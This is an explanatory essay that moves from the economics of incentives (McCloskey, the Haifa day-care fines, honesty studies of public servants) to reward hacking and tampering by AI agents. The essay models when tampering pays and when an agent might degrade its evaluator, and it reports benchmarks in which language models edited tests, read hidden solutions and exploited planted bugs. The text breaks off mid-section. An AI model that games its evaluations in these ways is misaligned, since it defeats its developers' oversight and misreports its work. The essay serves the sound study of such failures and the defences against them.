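The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey has argued in a series of books that incentives cannot explain why incomes in north-western Europe began their enormous rise in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Many earlier societies had secure property, working courts and busy markets, but none grew like this. She attributes the rise to a change in how people thought and talked. The Dutch and then the British began to treat merchants and inventors with respect, and to let ordinary people try out new ideas.

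An economist can reply that respect is a payoff, so if people begin to admire manufacturers, the reward for manufacturing goes up. Baumol counted both wealth and respect as rewards, and wrote that the industrial revolution had brought business people "a degree of wealth and a respect probably unprecedented in human history".

This reply works for a man who builds a factory because his neighbours will admire him, but not for one who would build it even if they sneered, because he has come to believe that making useful things is honourable. The second man's motives have changed, and if we counted his own approval as a payoff, the theory would again have the problem of fitting any choice. To tell the two men apart, a historian would need evidence from places where innovators worked without local respect.

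The English evidence that Baumol collected is compatible with either account. At least one important rule, on royal monopolies, had changed well before industry took off. By the late eighteenth century, according to Adam Smith, such monopolies were rarer in England than in any other country. But other pursuits still brought larger incomes than manufacturing. Hobsbawm estimated that at the end of the seventeenth century the richest merchants earned perhaps three times as much as the richest manufacturers, and that the wealthiest noble families probably had more than ten times the income of rich merchants. These figures make it unlikely that manufacturing attracted talent by offering the largest fortunes. They do not show what an ambitious newcomer could expect from each career, because few people could become great landowners.

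Inheritance law may have helped to make business respectable. The rule that had once sent the younger sons of noble families to war later pushed them into trade and industry, and Baumol thought their presence gave these occupations some social standing. If he was right, the rule changed what people did and esteem followed, as in Acemoglu's account of medieval merchants. But the rule was centuries old, so either the younger sons' alternatives or their attitudes must have changed.

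Comparing Britain with France does not settle the question, because historians disagree about the French nobility. One historian Baumol quotes reported that French nobles lost their rank if they went into business and envied the English lords who could do so freely. Another, Simon Schama, found French nobles at least as deeply involved in finance and industry as British ones, and noted that a royal edict had removed the last formal obstacles in 1765. If Schama is right, differences in the nobility's respect for business can't explain why Britain industrialized first. The edict also shows that a government can change some of the rules that make an occupation disgraceful.

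McCloskey's objection does little to weaken the claim that effort follows rewards, provided that esteem counts as a reward. It is a more serious problem for Baumol's advice to change the rules instead of waiting for the culture to change. If the reward that mattered most in the eighteenth century was a kind of respect that no legislature could have created, that advice leaves out the most important step. It is still unclear whether ideas did change first, and by enough to matter.

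### Fines that increase lateness

Governments can also change motives without meaning to. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind if a parent missed the four o'clock pick-up time. For four weeks in 1998 the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then had six randomly chosen centres introduce a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) per child for parents who came at least ten minutes late. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

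| | Before the fine | While the fine applied | After the fine ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with the fine** | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres without it** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine made lateness more expensive, yet lateness doubled. It stayed high after the fine ended, with more than twice as many late arrivals in the last month as in the first, although parents paid nothing for being late in either month. A model that predicted lateness from the official charge alone would have got both results wrong.

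The best-known explanation is crowding out, in which an incentive weakens a motive people already had. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of an economics textbook, suggests that most parents had been punctual because they thought it was right, or out of concern for the staff. The fine then made lateness seem like something they could buy, like vegetables. From results like this, the economist Samuel Bowles argues that the effects of incentives and moral motives often do not simply add together, although economists have usually assumed they do.

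Suppose that parents at a centre would be late 22 times a week if they thought only of their own convenience, and that concern for the teachers prevents 14 of those cases, leaving 8. A fine that deters 4 would cut lateness to 4 if the parents' concern stayed the same. But if the fine also destroys most of that concern, so that it now prevents only 2 cases, lateness rises to 16. A much larger fine that deterred 15 would cut lateness to 7 even if no concern were left. Crowding out is thus mainly a danger with weak incentives. Gneezy and Rustichini likewise thought that a very large fine would probably have ended the lateness.

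"A Fine Is a Price" also offers an explanation in which parents' motives do not change. Their contract did not say what would happen if they were late, and some may have feared that a centre would eventually exclude a child whose parents were late too often. When the centre announced a small fine, parents learned that this was probably the worst it would do. They still knew this after the fine ended, so they had no reason to become punctual again. On this account, the fine lowered the penalty parents expected, and they responded as economists would predict. Lateness rose over three or four weeks, which fits with parents gradually testing how much the centres would tolerate.

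We cannot tell from the Haifa data which explanation is right, and the result does not hold everywhere. When a French city fined parents for lateness, lateness did not rise as it had in Haifa. The city had involved parents in planning the fine, justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff, and could still exclude children as a last resort. These measures may have preserved parents' concern for the staff, or parents may have feared exclusion more than the fine. In survey experiments that asked people to imagine being such parents, those facing fines said they would be late less often, and fines had little effect on moral concern. However, hypothetical answers are weaker evidence than actual behavior.

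Motives may also change in different directions in different people. In the *Fee vs Fine* experiment, a penalty for taking money led some participants to start taking it and others to stop. The penalty also changed what people thought was socially acceptable, which explained part of both responses.

The objection therefore applies only in some cases. If small charges often had the effect they had in Haifa, almost any public regulation could be affected, as Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup point out in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*. They ask whether charging for plastic bags might increase their use. But firms that sue their rivals to harass them probably have little moral restraint for a charge to weaken, so Baumol's proposal to make them pay the other side's costs is fairly safe. A small charge is riskier where most people already behave well without one.

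### Honest and dishonest applicants

Even if nobody's motives change, a career can attract people whose motives differ from those of the general population. Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, tested this with 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore, India. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and wrote down the results. A reported 1 earned half a rupee and a reported 6 earned three rupees, so students could make more money by lying. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but a very high total was unlikely to be luck. An honest student would score 147 on average, and only one honest student in 100 would reach about 173, but 34 percent of the students reported totals at least that high.

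Students who reported totals above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to prefer a government job than those below it, although this estimate is only marginally significant. The result is clearer when Hanna and Wang use the full range of totals, with each standard deviation increase associated with a 4.2-point increase in that preference. Students who kept more of a sum they could have given to charity were also more likely to want to work for the government.

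To check that the dice task reflected real behaviour, Hanna and Wang gave it to 165 nurses at government health centres. Inspectors had recorded the nurses' attendance on surprise visits over about two years. Nurses with above-median totals were absent without justification about 7 percentage points more often than the rest. However, the nurses seemed to cheat much less than the students. Only 9 percent had totals that an honest person would reach one time in 100. We would not expect this if government service attracts dishonest people, but the two groups are not comparable because the nurses played at work and for sweets instead of money.

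Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2015), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite pattern in Denmark, which usually ranks as one of the least corrupt countries in the world. They studied 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. In each of 40 rounds, a student thought of a number, watched a die roll on a screen, and then reported whether the guess had been right. Each correct guess earned 2 kroner, or about 33 cents. Honest players guess right one time in six, so the share of rounds in which a student cheated is roughly

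6/5 × (correct guesses/40 − 1/6).

A student who reported 20 correct guesses probably cheated in about 40 percent of rounds. Students who put public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others.

Pay and generosity account for part of the Danish gap. Starting pay for these graduates was about 5,000 kroner a month higher with private employers than with the government. Students who cared most about pay cheated more and were less interested in public service, while those who gave more to charity cheated less and were more interested. Allowing for these two differences reduced the gap in cheating by 30 percent. Barfort and colleagues also asked students which sector they would choose at various rates of pay. As the government's offer improved, more of the students who cheated chose it. When the government offered at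 least 10,000 kroner a month more than private employers, the students who chose the public sector had cheated more than those who did not.

The two studies used different games, but this probably does not explain the reversal, because Barfort and colleagues found that cheating was related to students' other characteristics in much the same way in both studies. Comparing two countries cannot show what caused the reversal, but the obvious candidates are that Indian officials have more opportunities for corrupt income and that Danish officials earn less than they could elsewhere.

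Both explanations help defend Baumol's theory. People who care more about money than honesty go into government where it offers them more money, and stay out where it offers less. Payoffs therefore determine which motives prevail in each occupation. If a government makes corruption less profitable, it may attract more honest applicants as well as improve the behaviour of its current officials.

But both studies suggest that motives differ enough to matter. The Danish students all played the same game for the same money, yet Barfort and colleagues estimate that 14 to 17 percent practically never cheated and 17 to 23 percent cheated practically every time. The Indian nurses held the same kind of post, but their dice results still helped predict which of them would be absent. Payoffs may explain why one occupation has more dishonest people than another, but not why two people in the same occupation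 behave differently.

A policymaker who ignores how a reform changes who becomes an official can get its effect backwards. Suppose that 20 percent of a country's officials are dishonest, and that dishonest officials accept 50 percent of the bribes they are offered while honest ones accept 5 percent. Officials then accept 14 percent of bribes overall. The government raises their pay so that they have more to lose, and the two groups now accept 40 percent and 4 percent. If the same people stay in their posts, the overall rate falls to about 11 percent. If the higher pay gradually raises the dishonest share of officials to 40 percent, the overall rate rises to about 18 percent, even though both groups accept a smaller share of bribes than before.

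## Applying the argument to AI agents that can tamper with their reward

Higher pay for officials can change how they behave and who applies for the job. The payoff that AI developers use goes further by changing the agent itself. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, for instance by writing code, running it and correcting the errors. In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a program or a person gives the result a score, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to act more often in ways that scored well. Developers train the system by repeating this cycle many times.

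### Reward hacking and tampering

Reward is only a measure of what the developers want. Suppose they ask an agent for a program and reward it if the program passes some tests. The agent could write a program that works, write one that gives the right answers only on the tests, or edit the tests so that any program passes. The last two are reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the developers did not intend. Only editing the tests is tampering, because it alters the evaluation itself.

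*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a board-game agent that interferes with the sensor counting its score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes changing the reward function, the program that computes the reward, from feeding that program false information. A self-driving car would feed it false information if, instead of driving to its destination, it used a bug that made its GPS show it had arrived.

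Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, point out that a better description of the task helps against an agent that exploits a fixed evaluation, but not against one that tampers with its reward. Developers can prevent tampering only by keeping the agent from controlling its own reward.

### How far the economic terms fit

Most of Baumol's terms have a counterpart in training:

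| Economics | Training an AI agent |
|---|---|
| **Rules of the game** | How the evaluation turns results into reward, including checks and penalties |
| **Private return** | The reward |
| **Social return** | What the result is worth to everyone it affects |
| **Productive activity** | Doing the task |
| **Unproductive activity** | Tampering that leaves the task undone |
| **Destructive activity** | Tampering that also does damage, for example by deleting records |

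Rent is harder to apply to AI agents, because an agent has no other employer to leave for. Reward also differs from money because it does not have to come from someone else. An agent can give itself a perfect score without taking anything from other agents, unless the developers grade them against each other. Society still loses the work the agent did not do, and whatever people lose by trusting the false score. So we cannot assume that tampering will use up resources as competition for import licences did, or spread as raiding did in the farm economy.

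In the model by Murphy and colleagues, people choose between careers, and the damage depends on who chooses which. But a single AI agent can do some honest work and some tampering on the same task, so returns to ability are found by comparing weaker and stronger agents that face the same choice.

The biggest difference is that people need some idea of what a career pays before its pay can attract them, whereas training makes rewarded behaviour more common whether or not the agent wants reward or has any notion of it. The "as if" defence is therefore more convincing for AI agents than for officials, at least as an account of behaviour during training. Baumol's theory is best used here as a source of hypotheses. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses theories of crime in this way when it applies them to reward hacking, and does not claim that machines are offenders.

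### When tampering pays

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 if its work passes the evaluation and 0 if it fails. Let *p* be the chance that honest work passes, *q* the chance that tampering produces a pass, and *d* the chance that someone detects the tampering and cancels the reward. If detection is equally likely whether or not the tampering works, tampering earns more on average when

*q*(1 − *d*) > *p*.

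If tampering works 95 percent of the time and developers detect 10 percent of it, its expected reward is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. An agent that can solve 90 percent of its tasks gets more reward by working honestly, but one that can solve only 50 percent gets more by tampering, even if it is no less scrupulous.

The developers would have to detect more than 47 percent of tampering to make honest work the better choice for the weaker agent. Alternatively, they could keep the original detection rate and penalize agents they catch by more than 3.55 times the reward for a pass.

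Africa and Ting proved a related result. In their model, tampering is always possible and always earns the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns less on average. If honest work earns at most 0.9 on average, the agent gives up at least 0.1 on average with each honest step. Being honest now brings no later gain to offset this loss, because the agent can tamper at every step regardless. This is the case where *q* is 1 and *d* is 0, so tampering beats anything short of perfect work. A chance of detection gives a good but imperfect agent a reason to be honest.

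The rule understates the risk from strong agents that can choose task by task whether to tamper. An agent with a 90 percent success rate might always solve four-fifths of its tasks and solve the rest half of the time. If it can tell which tasks are hard, it can tamper with those alone and raise its average reward from 0.9 to 0.971. An agent that can check its work before submitting it can tamper only after an honest attempt has failed, which with the original numbers raises its average reward to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.855, or about 0.986. Greater skill then makes such an agent tamper less often, but tampering still increases its reward.

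### Whether capability makes tampering more attractive

A more capable agent is better at its tasks, but it is probably also better at tampering and at hiding it. The effect of capability therefore depends on which improves faster. The following numbers are illustrative:

| | Honest work passes | Tampering works | Developers detect it | Value of tampering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
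| **Weak agent** | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Honest work |
| **Middling agent** | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.72 | Tampering |
| **Strong agent** | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.89 | Honest work |
| **Strong agent, harder tasks** | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.89 | Tampering |

In the examples from the 1991 model, earnings had no upper limit, so everyone above a certain level of ability chose the activity where earnings rose faster. But a chance of success cannot exceed 1, so one option can overtake the other and then fall behind, as tampering does in the first three rows.

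The last row is probably the more important case. People tend to give better agents harder work, so the honest success rate can stay steady while tampering gets easier. An agent may also be able to edit the tests for a hard task as easily as those for a simple one. Better detection discourages tampering, so the theory alone does not imply that stronger agents will tamper more.

### Paying for what can be measured

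Even an agent that never tampers has to divide its effort between parts of the task that affect its score and parts that do not. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied the same problem in employees. If a school pays teachers for test scores, they may drill pupils in what the tests cover and neglect the pupils' curiosity and writing.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's basic model, an employee receives a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance. If the employee finds an hour's work equally hard on every task, a bonus for one task leads them to give no attention to tasks without a bonus. Their example is a contractor renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes, and the job is worthless without care. The best linear contract then offers no bonus for punctuality, although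 the owner values it. This result assumes that people will do some work for a fixed wage and will divide it as the employer asks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention tampering only briefly. They give the example of a South Carolina school that in 1989 caught a geography teacher giving her students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. They note that if employees can waste effort on manipulating the measure, the best bonus balances that waste against the extra work the bonus encourages.

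AI developers cannot simply reward every result equally, as an employer might pay a fixed wage, because the learning algorithm would have no information about which actions to make more common. The nearest equivalent to a fixed wage is to train less intensively on the score and rely on the agent's existing good habits. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cites research showing that reward hacking increases as training optimizes an imperfect measure more strongly.

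Employers can also restrict what employees do, and Holmstrom and Milgrom found that restrictions are most useful when performance is hard to measure. Developers might likewise deny an AI agent permission to edit the tests. This lowers *q* in the tampering rule without changing the reward for honest work.

### Wang and Huang's model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapted the multitask model to AI agents. The agent has a fixed amount of effort, such as computation, to divide among several qualities of its output, and the evaluation measures only some of them. Let *w* be what a quality is really worth to the developers and *r* its weight in the score. The agent behaves as if it gave each quality a weight of

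- λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the evaluation measures it;
- (1 − λ)*w* if it does not.

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the weight that goes to the score. The rest goes to aims the agent has internalized, which Wang and Huang assume match the developers' aims.

Suppose developers want a report to be readable and accurate and value the two equally, so *w* is 1 for each. The evaluation measures only readability, with *r* equal to 1. Effort *e* spent on either quality produces √*e* of it. If λ is 0.5, readability has a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 0.5. The agent does best when one more unit of effort would add the same weighted quality in either use, so it divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, or 4 to 1. Out of 100 units, it spends 80 on readability and 20 on accuracy, while the developers would have preferred 50 on each.

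| λ | Effort on readability | Effort on accuracy | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50 | 50 | None |
| **0.05** | 53 | 47 | 0.03 percent |
| **0.5** | 80 | 20 | 5 percent |
| **0.9** | 99 | 1 | 23 percent |

Wang and Huang proved that some distortion is inevitable whenever λ is above 0 and the evaluation leaves something out, so they call reward hacking a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug. But the proof does not show that the distortion is large, and almost nobody would notice it when λ is 0.05.

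Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools, because tools can interact. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality to check, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluation that covers five qualities per tool would measure 91 percent of them with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. They conclude that hacking then becomes more severe without limit.

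This does not follow from the proof that distortion exists. If the evaluation measures one of 100 equally valuable qualities, with λ still at 0.5 and the measured quality's score weight still at 1, the agent neglects the other 99 equally and loses only about half a percent of the possible value. That is less than it lost when the evaluation measured one quality out of two. If the score weight rises to 100, the loss is about 80 percent. So the damage depends on how strongly the score rewards what it measures, as well as on how much it leaves out.

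#### An error in the distortion index

Wang and Huang propose that developers calculate a distortion index, *D*, for each quality before they release an agent. *D* is the agent's weight on the quality divided by the quality's true value. Two claims about *D* in their Corollary 1 are not correct in general.

The corollary that the agent puts more effort into qualities with a higher *D* holds only if the qualities have equal true values. Suppose accuracy is worth 10 and readability is still worth 1. *D* is 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for readability, but the agent's weights are 5 for accuracy and 1 for readability, so about 96 percent of its effort goes to accuracy.

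The corollary also states that the agent invests too much in a measured quality when *D* is above 1 and too little when *D* is below 1. If readability's score weight in the original example is reduced from 1 to 0.8, its *D* becomes 0.9, so the corollary predicts too little effort on readability. But the agent's weights are then 0.9 for readability and 0.5 for accuracy, and it spends about 76 units on readability and 24 on accuracy, even though the two qualities have equal value. Because effort is limited, its division depends on the relative sizes of the multipliers, and doubling every *D* would leave it unchanged.

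Developers should not treat 1 as the dividing line, but the index is still useful for comparisons. When all qualities respond to effort in the same way as in this example, those with the highest *D* receive the most effort relative to what the developers would choose.

#### What the agent has internalized

Two agents with the same ability and the same evaluation will divide their effort differently if their values of λ differ. Wang and Huang's model therefore includes the dispositions that Baumol set aside. He set them aside because governments have little power to change what people want. That practical reason is much weaker for developers, who try to shape an agent's aims as well as its rewards.

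Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation. This would fail if the agent always suspected a hidden evaluation, because it would behave the same in both conditions and appear to have internalized the developers' aims even if it had not.

They also describe better evaluation and better internalized aims as complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. Their model implies the opposite near λ = 0. An agent with fully internalized aims already divides its effort as the developers would, so measuring more qualities adds nothing, whereas better evaluation is most valuable when the agent's aims are poor.

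### A threshold for degrading the evaluation

So far, the agent in this model takes the evaluation as given. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent will start spending effort to make its work harder to evaluate, for example by producing very complex output. They don't mean changing the evaluator's code, but the behavior is close to tampering because the agent gains by weakening the evaluation instead of working within it.

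Wang and Huang argue that a weak agent gains a lot from each unit of effort it spends on real work. A strong agent has already made the most valuable improvements, so it may gain more from confusing the evaluator than from more real work. If so, making an agent more capable could make its work worse, even if its aims stayed the same. They compare this to Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops when it is strong.

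Suppose an agent with *B* units of effort produces work worth √*B* and receives that value as its score. It can also spend 9 units on confusing the evaluator, which doubles the score for the work it produces with the rest. Its score is then 2√(*B* − 9), which is higher than √*B* when *B* is above 12. If the agent maximizes its score, it starts confusing the evaluator at that point, and the real value of its work drops from about 3.5 to 1.7. The value does not return to 3.5 until *B* reaches 21.

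Wang and Huang say they have not proved the conjecture. They have not shown that the net gain from degrading the evaluation keeps rising with capability, so there may be no single threshold. If the highest possible score in the example were 5, an agent with 25 units could reach it honestly and would have no reason to confuse anyone.

The model also has a gap. In its equations, a quality that the evaluation stops measuring no longer counts toward the score, so an agent that reduced the evaluation's coverage would only reduce its own payoff. The conjecture needs a further assumption, such as that evaluators give generous marks to work they cannot check. That is plausible for a hurried human reader, but less so for a program that rejects anything it cannot verify.

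### Agents that pursue reward

Everitt and colleagues studied agents that plan ahead to maximize reward. In one of their examples, an agent moves around a grid and pushes objects into a goal area. The developers want diamonds there, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user standing on one square will correct the mistake if the agent passes. Other squares let the agent switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. An agent that maximizes the reward it receives will set both to +1 and push every object into the goal area.

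The main solution Everitt and colleagues propose is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing directly from giving itself a more generous one. But if the agent foresees that a new function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to prevent any change, so it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that plans as if its current function will stay in force. This agent neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

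This approach removes the gain from tampering instead of raising the risk of detection. Everitt and colleagues prefer it because they doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable. The approach assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Agents can also still exploit a badly written reward function without altering it.

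In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) ask how an agent would come to pursue the reward signal. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. An agent reads the number through a camera and receives it as reward. Its experience so far fits equally well with the theory that reward depends on the number on the box and the theory that reward depends on the number the camera records.

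The agent can test whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.4, and the agent gives the camera theory only a 1 percent chance. If that theory is true, the agent could gain an extra 0.6 on each of the next 10,000 steps, or 6,000 in all. The expected gain is therefore 60, while a brief test would lose at most 0.4. The agent runs the test, receives a reward of 1, and from then on tries to control what the camera sees. Cohen and Hutter argue that it would never stop acquiring resources to protect the camera, and that this would endanger humanity.

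The conclusion assumes that the agent plans rationally over a long period, has no strong initial bias towards the box theory, and can test the theories with little loss. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) adds that an agent expecting to tamper later has a reason to behave well until then, so that nobody stops it. The rule *q*(1 − *d*) > *p* leaves this out because it treats each task separately.

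### Whether training produces such agents

Everitt and colleagues use the term "reinforcement learning agent" for any agent that optimizes its reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes that training will usually produce such an agent. He argues that reward strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to it, and that those processes need not involve thinking about reward.

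His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice trash, pick it up and throw it away. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no reason to press it, because training has never strengthened an interest in the button. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it could train the robot to stop cleaning up.

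Turner argues that selecting for reward in training need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but did not make this their main concern. Proofs that learning leads to reward-maximizing behaviour don't show that real agents will behave this way, because they require the agent to explore far more than any real agent could.

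Turner limited his argument to common training methods in which the agent does not learn a model of its environment to plan with. He accepted that an agent designed to maximize reward would tamper. He also did not analyse agents that start out as language models. These agents have already learned about reward from text, so training can strengthen their thoughts about it. Turner has since come to think reward-seeking is more likely for this reason.

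Varied training may also favour a habit of working out what the evaluation rewards. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which ways of thinking that are useful on every task can come to dominate. If an agent trains equally on ten kinds of task, a habit that suits one kind gets stronger only a tenth of the time, while working out what the evaluation rewards can get stronger on all ten, provided that what the agent learns on one task carries over to the others.

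### What training makes more common

Turner's argument does not show that agents won't tamper. It concerns what they want, and training can reinforce tampering in an agent that wants nothing. Suppose an agent tampers with probability π, which depends on an internal setting that training adjusts. In a standard version of reinforcement learning, each round of training changes that setting on average in proportion to

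π(1 − π)(*q*(1 − *d*) − *p*).

The last factor is the tampering rule. Its sign determines whether training makes tampering more or less common. The other factors affect how fast this happens, which depends on how often the agent already tampers. For the agent that solves half of its tasks, the last factor is 0.355. If that agent tampers half of the time, the whole expression is about 0.089. If it tampers once in 1,000 attempts, the expression is 250 times smaller, and if it never tampers, training doesn't change how often it tampers.

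In Baumol's theory, ambitious people can be relied on to notice a profitable opening. A partly trained agent may not notice that it can gain by tampering with its reward, especially if tampering takes several unusual steps. Payoffs therefore predict which behavior training would reinforce, but not whether the agent will ever try it. Turner advises keeping the reward button out of reach until the agent understands what pressing it would do.

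*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the measure that training improves from the outcomes an agent aims at. Given this distinction, Turner's claim is compatible with the tampering rule, because the rule describes the measure and several different aims could produce the same score. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that predictions of quite different motives are justified in the same way, since an agent with any of those motives would do well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the same point about reward-seeking, which is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal, but several closely related goals are also simple.

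These differences matter after training. Three agents might all edit their tests whenever they can during training, but for different reasons. One does it out of habit and will edit any tests it comes across. Another seeks reward and will work honestly wherever tampering is impossible. The third wants something else entirely and edits tests only to get through training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results once people use the agent.

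An agent's behavior in training cannot show whether it pursues the reward or the completed task, just as a record of refused bribes cannot show which officials fear the auditors. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer suggests a better test, making the agent choose between getting the reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting the reward.

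## Experiments on cheating by language models

An agent given a programming test that no correct program can pass must choose between completing the task and getting the score. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such tests by altering existing coding problems. In one problem, the instructions imply an answer of 2 but a test requires 3. They told agents to put the instructions ahead of the tests and not to edit the tests, so any agent that passed had cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the tasks adapted from real software projects, but on only 2.9 percent of short algorithmic problems altered in the same way.

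These agents were language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text. Their training had already ended, so passing a test earned no reward and didn't reinforce the behavior that led to it. The same is true of most of the experiments below, and the tampering rule therefore applies there only if agents carry over habits from training, when passing did earn a reward.

GPT-5's behaviour also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On short problems with contradictory tests, it cheated 92 percent of the time under loose instructions and 1 percent under the strictest ones, which told it to stop if a test was flawed. On the software projects, an option to stop and ask for human help cut cheating from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for OpenAI's o3. Without this option, an agent that worked honestly had to keep submitting work that failed. The option had much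 less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. All three models date from 2025.

### Harder tasks and higher stakes

If agents respond to relative payoffs, they should cheat more when honest work is less likely to succeed. In May 2026, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues) tested this on five models released within the previous year. The agents played three puzzles and could browse files containing the solution and the game's program, in which the researchers had planted a bug. In Wordle, for example, the program completed any guess that was too short with letters from the secret word. The researchers made Wordle harder by cutting the guesses from six to two, and the other puzzles harder by adding disks or shuffling tiles more thoroughly. Cheating rose with difficulty for most models and games.

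*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found the same pattern in 13 models from 2024 and 2025. The tasks included cleaning data, searching logs and making programs run faster. All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions, which had more data, tighter limits and additional checks but offered the same opportunities to cheat. The table shows results for five of the models, in percent.

| Model | Correct results | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on harder tasks |
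|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| **o3** | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Zero** | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| **GPT-4o** | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |

The harder tasks also took more steps to solve honestly, typically 23 instead of 12, so agents had more chances to cheat. This alone could account for o3's increase of two-thirds. It is less likely to explain the Wordle results, since the harder games allowed fewer guesses.

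Roth and colleagues also varied how much winning mattered. They simply told some agents to win, promised others rewards for winning and punishment for losing, and told a third group that another model would replace them if they failed. These differences had little effect on cheating, though Claude and Gemini cheated less under greater pressure.

The tampering rule helps to explain why difficulty mattered more than stakes. Let *p* and *q* again be the chances of succeeding honestly and by cheating. If a win is worth *R* and a loss costs *L*, an agent that cares only about the outcome gains

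(*q* − *p*)(*R* + *L*)

by cheating. Suppose cheating wins 80 percent of the time. If honest play wins 90 percent of easy games and 30 percent of hard ones, cheating pays only in the hard games. Multiplying *R* and *L* by ten makes the gain or loss from cheating ten times as large, but leaves the better choice the same.

However, stakes should matter to an agent that is reluctant to cheat but will do so if the gain is large enough. If the agent would give up 2 to avoid cheating, it will play a hard game honestly when *R* + *L* is 1, because cheating gains only 0.5. When *R* + *L* is 10, cheating gains 5 and the agent will cheat. The lack of such an effect suggests that the threats did not work as real stakes, or that the agents do not weigh their reluctance against the gain in this way. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect, since each model played only ten games for each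 combination of puzzle and prompt.

Many agents may also have played honestly because they never found a way to cheat. In a separate test with Wordle, Roth and colleagues hid the solution at six levels of difficulty. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read it every time when the prompt told them where it was, and never when they had to look for it. The other three models read it less often as it became harder to find. A hard puzzle may therefore increase cheating partly by giving agents a reason to search their environment. In one of their hard Wordle games, a model began by reading the game's program and noticed the bug before making a guess.

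### Rules and barriers

Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding hacks reduced cheating in all five models but did not end it. Barriers can work better than instructions. When Thaman restricted agents' access to files, protected the evaluation and checked each step of the work, cheating fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of attempts, while the share of correct results barely moved, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. In terms of the tampering rule, these measures made cheating less likely to succeed without making honest work harder.

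Roth and colleagues then compared 12 models on 21 games. Each model played several runs of three games, and a run counted as cheating if the agent used a planted hack in any game. Cheating rates averaged 17.2 percent and ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. The instructions did not say whether agents could read other files, so some of these cases may have been curiosity. How often a model used one kind of hack also poorly predicted how often it used another. For example, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60 percent of runs but read a hidden solution in only 10 percent.

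### Stronger models and reasoning training

Two studies from May 2026 seem to disagree about whether better models cheat more. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large projects, from a program that reads data files to an entire operating system. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking as

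share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

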